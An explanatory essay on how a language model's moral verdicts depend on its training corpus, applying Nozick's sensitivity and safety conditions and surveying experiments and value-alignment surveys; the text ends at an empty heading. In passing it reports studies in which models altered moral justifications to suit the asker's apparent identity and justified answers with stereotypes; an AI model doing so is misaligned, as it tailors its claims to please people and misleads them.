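# How a Language Model's Moral Verdicts Depend on the Culture of Its Training Text, and What This Means for Moral Knowledge

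## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, called its corpus. Its answers to moral questions depend partly on what that corpus contained. The model talkie, trained only on text from before 1931, completed a sentence about interracial marriage with the word "unsuccessful", giving the reason that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". GPT-5.5, trained on modern text, took the opposite side from talkie on ten of the twelve moral questions that Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) put to both models in *Time Machine Experiments*.

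People have long had a similar worry about themselves, since someone raised in another century would very probably hold different moral views. Philosophers disagree about how much this should trouble anyone. Researchers can't rerun a person's upbringing, but they can do something roughly equivalent with a model by training a second one on different text. The results bear on whether a model's moral verdicts could ever amount to knowledge, and whether a person could gain knowledge by relying on them.

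### Where a model's verdicts come from

Training has two stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, the model receives stretches of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

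where $w_t$ is the token that actually stood at position $t$. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the author in fact wrote. Truth does not appear in the formula. It can help indirectly, since a model that has picked up the boiling point of water will predict a chemistry textbook better, but only so far as the textbook's author got the boiling point right. Much the same goes for morals. If most authors in a corpus assume that people of different races should not marry, then disapproval is the likely continuation of a sentence on the subject, and pretraining pushes the model towards it whether or not those authors were right.

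A model fresh from pretraining continues text and is not much good at answering questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which is further training on chosen examples, preferences or rewards. talkie is a convenient case because *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes both stages. The developers pretrained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law. They then trained it on pairs of instructions and responses drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, encyclopedias and similar texts. Next, they had talkie answer new prompts and trained it towards the answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated higher. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. A last round used conversations between talkie and another modern model. Levine and colleagues concede that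 this kind of feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically".

The extent of such influence is hard to judge from the outside. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) designed their post-training to limit it. They accepted a training response only if its words came from a source passage written before their cutoff, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". They thought removing modern facts was not enough, because modern habits of language and meaning would still get in.

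Post-training can shape a model's moral answers. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) suggests that tuning on human preferences may give models strong leanings even where common-sense morality has no obvious answer. Researchers can also steer the process on purpose. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports how often models fine-tuned to different ethical outlooks, including virtue ethics, consequentialism and deference to authority, agreed with statements typical of each outlook. So when a commercial chatbot condemns racial discrimination, it may be because of its corpus, examples its developer chose, or both, and comparing two finished products will not separate these influences.

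### Verdicts and beliefs

In this report, a verdict is a model's answer to a moral question. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Yakura and colleagues sampled each of their twelve items 25 times with this randomness and once without it, and gave priority to the side that most of the answers took. On euthanasia and on hitting children as punishment, the answers fell on both sides. In 94 of 300 preliminary samples, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a position, and the researchers then restricted it to two options.

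A model's verdict is therefore better thought of as the direction in which most of its answers lean when the question is asked in a specified way. Even then, it may be unclear whether an answer is a moral judgment. talkie's answer "unsuccessful" could be a prediction about how such marriages turn out, with disapproval only implied.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model believes its moral verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers used a simple linear test to detect moral distinctions in a model's internal activity, which suggests that something stable underlies what the model says. It also reviews work in which models changed their moral justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking, which suggests the opposite.

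We can address the question about knowledge without first settling whether a model has beliefs. A thermometer has no beliefs, but we can still ask whether its reading would have been lower in a colder room. Similarly, we can ask whether a model would have given the same verdict if that verdict had been false.

One can also ask about the user. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to break a promise to a dying relative, and accepts the reply, clearly has a belief, and she formed it by consulting the model. People's moral views may well change in this way, and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) investigates whether such changes last for weeks and extend to real-world decisions.

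One version can apply without the other. Suppose two chatbots each give a perfectly stable verdict on promises to the dying, but their verdicts conflict. If a user could just as easily have opened the other chatbot, she could easily have come away with the opposite belief.

### Close worlds, sensitivity and safety

A true belief can fall short of knowledge because it is true by luck. In Bertrand Russell's standard example, a person glances at a clock that shows noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief that it is noon is true and she has a decent reason for it, but almost nobody would say she knows the time.

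Several philosophers have tried to say what is missing by looking at what would have happened if things had been slightly different. They consider close worlds, which could easily have come about and differ little from the actual one. A world in which the person looked at the clock five minutes later is close, but a world without clocks is too different to count. They also hold fixed the method, meaning how the person formed the belief. If someone reads the temperature off a good thermometer, it does not matter that she would have guessed badly without it, since guessing is another method.

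Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive. A person $S$ who believes a proposition $P$ by a method $M$ knows it only if, were $P$ false, $S$ would not believe $P$ by $M$. In symbols, leaving the method implicit,

$$\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(P)$$

where the boxed arrow stands for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". To test the condition, one goes to the closest world in which $P$ is false and looks at what the person believes there. A working thermometer passes easily. It reads 20 degrees; had the room not been at 20 degrees, it would have read something else, and the person looking at it would not have believed that the room was at 20.

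Accounts of safety share the idea that a person knows a true proposition only if she could not easily have believed it falsely, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* puts it. The condition's main defenders are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa. To apply it, we reverse the comparison and start from the nearby worlds in which she still forms the belief by the same method, then check whether the belief is true in them. The belief in Russell's clock case fails this test, because if the person had looked a few minutes earlier or later, she would still have believed that it was noon, and she would have been wrong.

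Sensitivity and safety are different conditions, even though the thermometer meets both and the clock meets neither. A person's belief that they are not a bodiless brain fed with illusions is insensitive, because they would still hold it if it were false. But the belief may be safe, because a world of bodiless brains could not easily have come about.

Defenders of safety differ over how much error to allow. Williamson, and Sosa in the version he first defended, permit no false beliefs in any close world, while Pritchard permits none in the closest worlds but tolerates a few in those further out. None of them requires the person to form the belief in every close world. Someone who looks away at a squirrel and so forms no belief about the approaching car has made no mistake about the car. By the same reasoning, false answers count against the safety of a model's verdicts, but sometimes declining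 to answer does not.

### Three questions about one verdict

Suppose the thermometer reads 20 degrees. The reading would have been different if the factory had printed the scale wrongly, and this is true of every thermometer. Whether the reading would have changed with the temperature of the room is a separate question, and so is whether the factory was ever at any real risk of printing the scale wrongly. Someone who confused these three points could argue that no one can learn the temperature from a thermometer. The corresponding points about a model's moral verdicts are just as easy to confuse.

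A verdict has what this reference calls corpus-dependence if it would have changed had the corpus come from a different moral culture while the moral truth stayed the same. Experiments can measure this because researchers can replace a corpus. The ten disagreements out of twelve suggest that many verdicts are corpus-dependent, but they are only rough evidence. Yakura and colleagues looked for contested questions, and they took four of the twelve from a pool built from the survey items on which American opinion had moved furthest within each subject, so the proportion should not be read as a rate for moral questions in general. They do not list which ten questions divided the models. GPT-5.5 and talkie also differ in size and in how their developers trained them, not only in the age of their text. A fairer comparison would use the twin that Levine and colleagues built for talkie, which has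 the same architecture and training compute but was trained on the modern web.

Now leave the training procedure alone and let the moral truth differ instead. Would the model still have given the same verdict? This is the question of sensitivity, and no experiment can reach it directly, since nobody can make cruelty permissible for an afternoon and retrain the model to see what happens. Any answer has to come from an account of how moral facts affect what people write, if they affect it at all. (Many philosophers also hold that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, which makes the question hard even to state.)

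A verdict is safe if the same training could not easily have produced a false one. A replaced corpus matters here too, but only if the replacement could easily have happened. talkie's developers deliberately excluded nearly a century of text, which the makers of a commercial chatbot are unlikely to do by mistake. A different balance of languages in the corpus, or different guidance to the people who rate answers in post-training, seems a much nearer possibility. It also matters whether a model trained on other text reached its verdict by the same method. It did if the method is "learn from whatever one's culture has written", but not if the method is "learn from this corpus", in which case the comparison is irrelevant to safety. Safety is vague for people as well as machines, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that anyone is unlikely to settle exactly which possible worlds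 count as close.

Evidence of corpus-dependence therefore does not settle either question about knowledge. A model's verdict that slavery is wrong might well have been different if slaveholders had written its corpus, but the verdict could still be safe if no developer could easily have ended up with such a corpus. Finding no corpus-dependence would not, by itself, do much to show that models have moral knowledge. If every human culture shared some moral error, models trained on any of their writings would tend to repeat it, and their agreement would show only that the error was widespread. An argument from the experiments to the conclusion that models have no moral knowledge needs a further premise, either about which worlds are close or about how moral facts and moral writing are connected.

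### Moral realism

The implications for moral knowledge depend largely on one's view of moral truth. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, a ban on interracial marriage was unjust in 1930 even where nearly everyone approved of it, and if two models' verdicts really contradict each other, at least one is false.

The difficulty is sharpest for realists who also hold that moral facts cause nothing. This position is common among non-naturalists, who take moral facts to be something over and above the facts that the sciences study. Temperature is among the causes of a thermometer's reading, because warm air makes the liquid expand. The causes of a model's moral verdict include its parameters, the training text, and the people who wrote that text, with their upbringing, laws and newspapers. If moral facts cause nothing,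 the injustice of the ban is not among the causes of either the verdict that condemns the ban or the verdict that approves of it. The realist may be right that one of these verdicts is true, but has yet to explain why training should have led to the true one other than by luck.

Realists already face this problem with humans. Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs, and that those beliefs therefore lose their justification if they are supposed to be about truths independent of anyone's mind. Klenk (2022) writes in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat* that prominent non-naturalists regard such arguments as "their most arduous test". He also quotes the realist Russ Shafer-Landau's remark that falling back on moral truths nobody can know "has just about zero appeal".

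Realists who identify moral facts with natural facts can more easily explain how a corpus could reflect them. If wrongness consists partly in the suffering that an act causes, a corpus can contain evidence of moral facts, because suffering leads people to complain and some of their complaints end up in print. That evidence may still be too weak to correct for everything else in the corpus, and Klenk counts important kinds of naturalist realism among the views that debunking arguments threaten.

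## What sensitivity and safety require of a moral verdict

A model's moral verdict can be true by luck, as a stopped clock can show the right time. Philosophers have stated the conditions that exclude such luck in several ways. These versions mostly give the same results for clocks and thermometers but different results for moral principles, and a verdict's dependence on the training corpus counts against it under only some versions.

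### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gives four conditions for a person $S$ to know that $P$:

1. $P$ is true.
2. $S$ believes that $P$.
3. If $P$ were not true, $S$ would not believe that $P$.
4. If $P$ were true, $S$ would believe that $P$.

Condition 3 is sensitivity, and condition 4 is usually called adherence. By adherence, Nozick means that $S$ would still believe $P$ in the close worlds where $P$ is true, which is a stronger requirement than $S$ believing $P$ and $P$ being true in the actual world. When sensitivity and adherence both hold, he says that the belief tracks the truth.

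Nozick adds adherence because of cases like this one from Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a country's dictator, and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Later every paper and broadcaster falsely denies the story, and everyone who meets the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One reader misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick holds that this reader does not know the dictator is dead, because he too would have given up the belief if he had seen a later edition. The reader resembles a language model in that what he believes depends on which text reached him.

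Both conditions need a clause about method. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, a paper on when information should lead someone to give up a belief, retell Nozick's reason. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks healthy and concludes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed he was well in any case. She still seems to know, because looking at him is a good way to find out, and the family's reassurances are a different method. Write $U_M$ for "$S$ uses method $M$ to settle whether $P$" and $B_M(P)$ for "$S$ believes $P$ by $M$". The conditions become

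$$\text{Sensitivity:}\quad (\neg P \wedge U_M) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B_M(P)$$

$$\text{Adherence:}\quad (P \wedge U_M) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B_M(P)$$

For a model, $B_M(P)$ stands for its giving the verdict $P$ after training and questioning of the kind $M$ describes.

### A narrow and a wide form of safety

Sosa's early version of safety is Nozick's sensitivity turned round: if $S$ were to believe $P$, then $P$ would be true. It concerns one proposition only. In what follows this is the narrow form of safety:

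$$\text{Narrow:}\quad \text{in every close world where } B_M(P), \; P \text{ is true.}$$

Clarke-Doane and Baras give an example that calls for more. Someone works out tips by rules that are unreliable in general but always give the right answer to "what is 20% of \$9.98?" She could not easily have gone wrong about this sum, and yet her belief hardly seems safe, since the same rules would have misled her about the next bill. The wide form of safety therefore covers similar propositions too, including the opposite answer to the original question:

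$$\text{Wide:}\quad \text{in every close world, for every } Q \text{ similar enough to } P, \text{ if } B_M(Q) \text{ then } Q \text{ is true.}$$

Williamson's later statements are of the wide kind. Piller quotes one in *Beware of Safety* that also requires the method only to be close to the actual one, not identical with it. Pritchard at first limited his condition to propositions that might have been false. *Global Safety* describes how he later widened it to everything the person might easily have come to believe on the same basis.

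Adherence and wide safety are overlapping but distinct conditions. If a retrained model reverses a true verdict, the original verdict fails both conditions, provided the retraining counts as a close possibility. If the retrained model declines to answer, the verdict fails only adherence, which makes adherence a rather harsh condition on its own. Reversed verdicts are a more serious worry than refusals to answer.

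### Principles that could not have been false

Moral realists commonly hold that the most basic moral truths are necessary, meaning true in every possible world. Clarke-Doane and Baras give the reasoning, which goes in steps:

1. Two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. (Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the non-moral.)
2. Take an act that is wrong, and let $F$ be a full description of it in non-moral terms, however long.
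3. Anything that fits $F$, in any possible world, must then be wrong as well. So the principle "whatever is $F$ is wrong" is true in every possible world.
4. To test a verdict on this principle for sensitivity, one would go to the closest world in which the principle is false. There is no such world, and on the standard account of "if it were" sentences, one whose first half is impossible counts as true automatically. The verdict is therefore sensitive.
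5. To fail the narrow form of safety, the model would have to endorse the principle in some close world where the principle is false. No such world exists here either, so the verdict cannot fail.

The argument concerns principles that either state their exceptions or have none, as is plausibly true of "torturing someone for fun is wrong." It does not concern slogans such as "lying is wrong," which may have exceptions and so be false as stated.

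None of the steps depends on how the model arrived at its verdict. *Global Safety* illustrates the problem with the case of Paige, who multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that produces answers at random. It shows 156, which is correct, and she believes it. Her belief meets the narrow form of safety because 12 times 13 could not have been anything else, but she doesn't know the answer. A model that judged moral principles by tossing a coin would also meet this form of safety whenever its verdict happened to be correct.

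This also means that passing these two tests is no evidence that a verdict is right. If talkie and GPT-5.5 contradict each other on some basic principle, the correct model's verdict is automatically sensitive and narrowly safe, but we would have to know which model is correct before we could say which verdict passes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick himself accepted that sensitivity cannot be a condition on knowledge of necessary truths.

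Corpus-dependence can still count against adherence and the wide form of safety. Suppose that torturing someone for fun is necessarily wrong. This principle is then true in every close world, so adherence requires that the model would endorse it in all of them. If the training corpus in one of those worlds would have led the model to reject the principle, adherence fails. Wide safety also fails, because the rejection is a false answer to the same question.

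Clarke-Doane argues in *Debunking Arguments* that a strong causal explanation of people's moral beliefs helps to make them safe, even if it never mentions moral truth. If natural selection was bound to give people their basic moral beliefs, they could not easily have had different ones, and if those beliefs are also necessarily true, they could not easily have had false ones. With models, by contrast, experiments that replace the training corpus can show directly that a model would have given a different verdict if trained on other text, but not that it could easily have given that verdict.

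### Attempts to restore sensitivity

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call a conditional sentence true merely because its "if" clause is impossible. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, compares "If you were the number two, you would be even" with "If you were the number two, you would be odd." Nobody could be a number, but the first sentence seems true and the second false. If we can reason about impossible suppositions in this way, we can also ask what a model would have said if torture for fun had been permissible and everything else had stayed the same.

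If moral facts cause nothing, as some realists think, then people would have written the same sentences even if torture were not wrong. Training would have produced the same parameters, and the model would still have condemned torture, so its verdict is insensitive. This argument applies equally to a verdict that every corpus ever written would produce, so it does not depend on comparing corpora. Restoring sensitivity in this way therefore makes the experiments on training data largely irrelevant.

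Clarke-Doane objects that the argument would rule out far too much knowledge. If, impossibly, atoms arranged in the shape of a chair did not make up a chair, people would still have believed that they did, yet nobody concludes from this that people don't know they are sitting on chairs. Likewise, if seven had somehow not been prime, mathematicians would presumably still have believed that it was, and any model trained on their books would still have labelled it prime. This objection is strong, and anyone who wants to use impossible suppositions against moral verdicts in particular needs either to explain why the same reasoning doesn't count against arithmetic or to accept that it does.

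Rationalists can object to an earlier step in the argument. Rationalism, as Bogardus uses the term, holds that people sometimes grasp a moral truth directly, with no feeling or impression in between, and so would have grasped a different one if the moral truth had been different. If some of the people who wrote the training text had this ability, their writing would have been different too. A model might then inherit some sensitivity from them, but only to the extent that their insights outweighed everything else in the corpus.

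Another approach keeps the question but uses conceptual possibility instead of strict possibility. If either "Eating meat is always wrong" or its denial is a necessary truth, they cannot both be possible in the strict sense. Both are still conceptually possible, because a person can fully understand each without knowing which is true. We can then ask whether the model would have given the same verdict on either supposition. This is closer to what a user wants to know, because she consults the model when she can't tell which supposition is correct. For realists of the kind just described, however, the answer is the same as before, because on either supposition the training text is what people actually wrote. Unproved mathematical conjectures are open in the same sense, so the difficulty about mathematics also returns.

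*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017) instead replaces the standard conditionals with non-standard ones, so that a tracking account can cover necessary truths. Bogardus would drop sensitivity altogether. He borrows a case from Roger White in which fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match give jurors overwhelming evidence that a defendant is guilty. The jurors are entitled to dismiss the theory that conspirators planted all of this evidence. But if conspirators had planted it, the jurors would have had the same evidence and still dismissed the theory. If their dismissal is reasonable despite being insensitive, insensitivity alone cannot discredit a moral verdict.

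### Which other questions count

The wide form of safety avoids the problem of necessary truths only if we specify which questions are similar enough to count. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have no helpful answer. The choice makes a large difference for a language model because it answers questions about tax law, Latin grammar and football with the same parameters that it uses for ethics. If all these answers counted, one wrong football score would make its verdict on torture unsafe.

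*Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes the tightest sensible limit, under which a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. Paige's belief is therefore unsafe, because she could easily have read off another product. We can also apply this test to models without deciding who is right. For instance, Yakura and colleagues received answers on both sides about euthanasia. If those answers really contradict each other, some of them were false, and a user who took a single answer could easily have received a false one. The majority answer across many responses might still be safe.

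*Global Safety* favours counting all the beliefs that someone might easily have formed during one inquiry. If a user is trying to work out what she owes her ageing parents, these would include beliefs based on the model's advice about money, honesty and time, as well as on its answer to her first question.

Piller thinks the whole discussion has confused whether a belief stays true in every close possible world with whether the believer is well placed to get the right answer, whatever it turns out to be. He thinks only the second is worth wanting. Suppose someone answers every moral question by holding up a card that reads "Yes, that is wrong". When the question is about torture, the card's answer is stable and true in every possible world. But the card is useless as a moral adviser, because its answer would be the same if the question were about returning a library book. Piller concludes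 that being safe from error consists in being sensitive to the relevant distinctions. One can look for this sensitivity in a model by asking it about cases that differ.

### Verdicts on particular cases

The moral claim "It was wrong of Anna to read Ben's diary" is contingent, because Ben might have asked her to read it. Verdicts on other particular cases are contingent in the same way, since the facts of each case could have been different, and so sensitivity applies to them in the ordinary way. The closest world in which Anna did nothing wrong is presumably one where Ben gave permission, not one where the morality of privacy is different. A researcher can therefore test the verdict without retraining the model, by adding Ben's permission to the case and checking whether the model changes its answer.

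However, someone must first use a moral principle to decide which changes to the story should reverse the verdict. A model trained on segregationist writing might very reliably approve of a marriage when both partners are white and disapprove when one is not. By the standards of its corpus, the model is highly sensitive to the relevant facts. But if the principle is false, the model is responding to a difference that doesn't matter morally. Passing the test therefore shows that a model can apply a principle to cases, but the principle itself is still subject to all the difficulties about necessary truths.

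Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, carried out a large experiment of roughly this kind. They took 302 dilemmas in which a person must either follow a moral rule or break it, such as whether to kill a gang leader in order to save hostages. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions in up to three ways, and the researchers reviewed the results. One rewriting spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another added vivid detail about suffering, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages became "your family". The two available actions stayed the same. Sauter and Schirmer then put the dilemmas to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model answered each description 60 times, over three ways of asking, two orders of the options and ten repetitions. For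 a dilemma $x$ and a rewriting $v$, the quantity of interest was

$$\text{shift} = p(\text{break the rule} \mid v(x)) - p(\text{break the rule} \mid x)$$

Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, most of them by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that initially broke the rule rarely moved about as far as the others. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on the models overall. Among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, closeness had the largest effect, at 12 points, compared with about 8 for the benefits. The researchers could also make a model respond more or less strongly to context by altering its internal activity.

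These results show that the wording of a case affects moral verdicts, but they don't show sensitivity in Nozick's sense. That would require changes to the description that also change the right answer, and it is doubtful that these do. Adding terrified screams to the story doesn't change the number of hostages or the danger they are in. If the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same, that is evidence of instability, which bears on adherence and wide safety. Whether family ties change the right answer is more debatable, since many people think that we owe more to our relatives than to strangers. The average shifts are also modest. If a model breaks the rule in 20 answers out of 100 and a new description raises that to 30, it still follows the rule in 70, so its majority verdict stays the same, although individual dilemmas may differ considerably from the average. A more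 direct test would use changes that nearly everyone agrees should reverse the verdict, such as Ben's permission.

### How narrowly to describe the method

A training run can be described in many ways, from the narrow "learn from this corpus" to the broad "learn from whatever text is at hand". Other corpora matter to a verdict's safety only under the broad description. Epistemologists have no agreed way to choose between such descriptions, and they call this the generality problem.

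A case in *Global Safety* suggests that describing the method narrowly can make safety too easy to satisfy. Tom feels feverish and picks a thermometer at random from a box. It correctly reads 38.2 degrees, but it is the only one in the box that works. If his method is "use this thermometer", his belief is safe, since this thermometer would not have given a wrong reading. Intuitively, though, he does not know his temperature, because he could easily have picked a broken one. A user who chooses among several conflicting chatbots for no reason is in the same position, even if the one she chooses is excellent.

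Bogardus offers a case on the other side. You drive home across a sturdy bridge that some teenagers tried to blow up that morning, failing only because their matches were wet. Your crossing is safe, even though the bridge would have been dangerous if they had succeeded. He uses the case against the argument that evolution could easily have taken another course and left humans with other moral beliefs. A method can be safe when someone uses it, even if something nearly spoiled it earlier. A defender of a model's verdicts could likewise say that our moral literature might have turned out much worse, but the model learned from the literature we have.

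An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a limit to this defence. A woman sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes, which would have looked the same, she does not know that the shoes are red, even though the world with white shoes has a different history from ours. Her case seems to differ from the bridge because the bridge is sound, while her way of looking is already defective, since she can't tell red from white under red light. Pretraining looks more like the red light, because it rewards a model as much for predicting a mistaken moral consensus as for predicting a correct one. The comparison also requires that the model could easily have been trained on a mistaken corpus.

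Williamson distinguishes methods very finely, partly by facts the person may be unaware of. On his view, concluding that someone is married from her wedding ring is one method if she wears the ring reliably and another if she does not. Applied to models, this would make learning from morally reliable authors a different method from learning from unreliable ones. A model that learned from reliable authors would then give safe verdicts, but nobody could use this to check whether a model's verdicts were safe without already knowing which authors to trust. Williamson accepts this kind of circularity because he thinks that judgments about safety and knowledge depend on each other, but this is little help to a developer who wants to test a model.

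### How close another corpus is

The other choice is how close a possibility must be to count. Nozick discusses a man who sees a barn in a region full of papier-mâché imitations. The man does not know that it is a barn, because an imitation would have fooled him. If the imitations are all in another country, he can still know. Any developer could get old segregationist newspapers from archives, but the newspapers threaten a modern model's verdict only if they might easily have made up most of its corpus.

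Closeness therefore depends on how developers gather text, not on how much two corpora differ. A corpus from 1900 and one from an unfamiliar modern religious movement might differ equally from the text a company used, but the company might have been far more likely to include a large amount of the latter. The relevant facts are which websites developers can copy, which publishers refuse permission, how developers filter text, and what share they give each language.

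Bogardus argues that knowledge does not require safety. He imagines an atomic clock that is working perfectly at 8:22, although a radioactive sample beside it could freeze it at that reading at any moment. Someone who looks at 8:22 could easily have looked a moment later and been wrong, but he thinks she obviously knows the time. If he is right, a model's verdict could count as knowledge even if the model could easily have been trained on a different corpus and reached a false verdict. However, his example relies on the clock being an outstandingly good instrument, and it is disputed whether training on text is an outstandingly good way to reach moral truth.

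### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of method and of close corpora. A developer has a model that condemns a certain practice. She retrains it 100 times on the same corpus, changing only the random starting values, and 99 of the new models also condemn the practice. She trains ten more on different modern corpora, and eight condemn it. She trains two on historical corpora, and neither does. Assume that every model that does not condemn the practice approves of it, and allow an error rate of at most 5%.

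| Training runs | Same verdict | Error rate if the verdict is true | Error rate if the verdict is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, new random start | 99 of 100 | 1% | 99% |
| Other modern corpora | 8 of 10 | 20% | 80% |
| Historical corpora | 0 of 2 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the practice is wrong. If the method is "learn from this corpus", only the top row matters, and the verdict is safe. If the method is "learn from whatever modern text is available", the verdict is unsafe, because the 20% in the middle row is well over the limit. If historical text could easily have been available too, the verdict is even less safe.

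It would be tempting to add everything up. Five models out of 112 disagree, which is about 4.5% and just inside the limit, but only because retraining on the same corpus was cheap and the developer did a lot of it. The runs need weights that reflect how easily each kind could have come about. Leave the historical corpora out, and let $w$ be the weight of the other modern ones. The error rate is then

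$$0.01(1-w) + 0.20w = 0.01 + 0.19w$$

which stays within 5% as long as $w$ is no more than about 0.21. So the verdict is safe if there was at most about a one in five chance that the developer would have ended up with one of the other modern corpora. Ten corpora are not many, either. With a true error rate of exactly 5%, two or more errors in ten would turn up about 9% of the time.

The 5% limit is more lenient than the leading accounts of safety. Williamson rejects the idea that safety means a small risk, partly because small risks add up. A user who accepts 100 independent verdicts, each with a 1% chance of error, has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one falsehood. The single model that dissented after a new random start is surely about as close as a possibility can be. Neither Williamson nor Pritchard allows an error that close, so that model's dissent might make the verdict unsafe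 even in the top row.

If the practice is instead permissible and the verdict false, the developer's counts are the same. Her 99 matching models are all wrong, as are most of the other modern models, and the two historical ones are right. The stable verdict in the top row is then an error, and training the model another thousand times on the same corpus would only reproduce it.

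## Surveys of whose values deployed models match

Few researchers can afford to retrain a model a hundred times, as the developer in the worked example did. It is far cheaper to give a finished model the survey questions that pollsters ask people, compare its answers with those of several human populations, and see which population it most resembles.

Two surveys supply most of the questions. The Pew Research Center regularly polls a panel of people across the United States. The World Values Survey compares countries, and its seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Some World Values Survey questions ask for a moral verdict, such as how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. Others ask how happy people are or whether they trust others, so a model whose answers resemble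 a country's across the whole survey may only partly share its moral views.

### The alignment score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, devised a score for this resemblance. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer, left out any option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They then compared this distribution, $D_1$, with the shares of people who chose each answer, $D_2$. Over a set of questions $Q$, the score is

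$$A(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N - 1} \right)$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. To find $W$, one works out the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other, where moving some probability costs its amount times the number of steps it travels along the scale. The largest possible cost is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the distributions are identical.

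Suppose a survey asks whether lying to an employer is justified, with three possible answers.

| | Never | Sometimes | Always | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.65 |

To turn Model A's answers into the population's, we move 0.3 of the probability two steps, from "always" to "never". The distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the score is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70. For Model B, we move 0.3 by one step and 0.2 by two, so the distance is 0.7 and the score is 0.65.

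Model A leans the opposite way from the population but scores higher than Model B, which always gives the population's most common answer. Model A scores higher because its answers are about as spread out as people's. If a model's verdict is the side on which most of its answers fall, a high alignment score does not guarantee that the model and the population share a verdict.

### The studies of 2023 and 2024

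Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from Pew's panel to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every group was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

Models with only pretraining came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models with post-training on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. The differences were modest. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative, while davinci, which had only pretraining, scored 0.774 and 0.772. The tuned model therefore matched both groups less closely, with a larger drop for the very conservative. One reason for its lower scores is that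 it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, which lowers the score just as it did for Model B. On religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) extended the comparison to other countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model sometimes justified its answer with stereotypes.

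Psychologists call many of the populations near the top of such lists WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They coined the term to criticise their own field, which had drawn most of its experimental subjects from these societies and then generalised to everybody. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues examined whether models were skewed towards the same societies. They took 1,000 answers to each survey question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with answers from 65 nations. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay. The resemblance was weaker for countries that were culturally more distant from the United States.

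Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five GPT models only ten questions and placed their answers on a map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had made this map by reducing each country's survey answers to two coordinates. One runs from survival values, which put material security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They were closest to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and furthest from the countries the map labels African-Islamic.

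### Newer models

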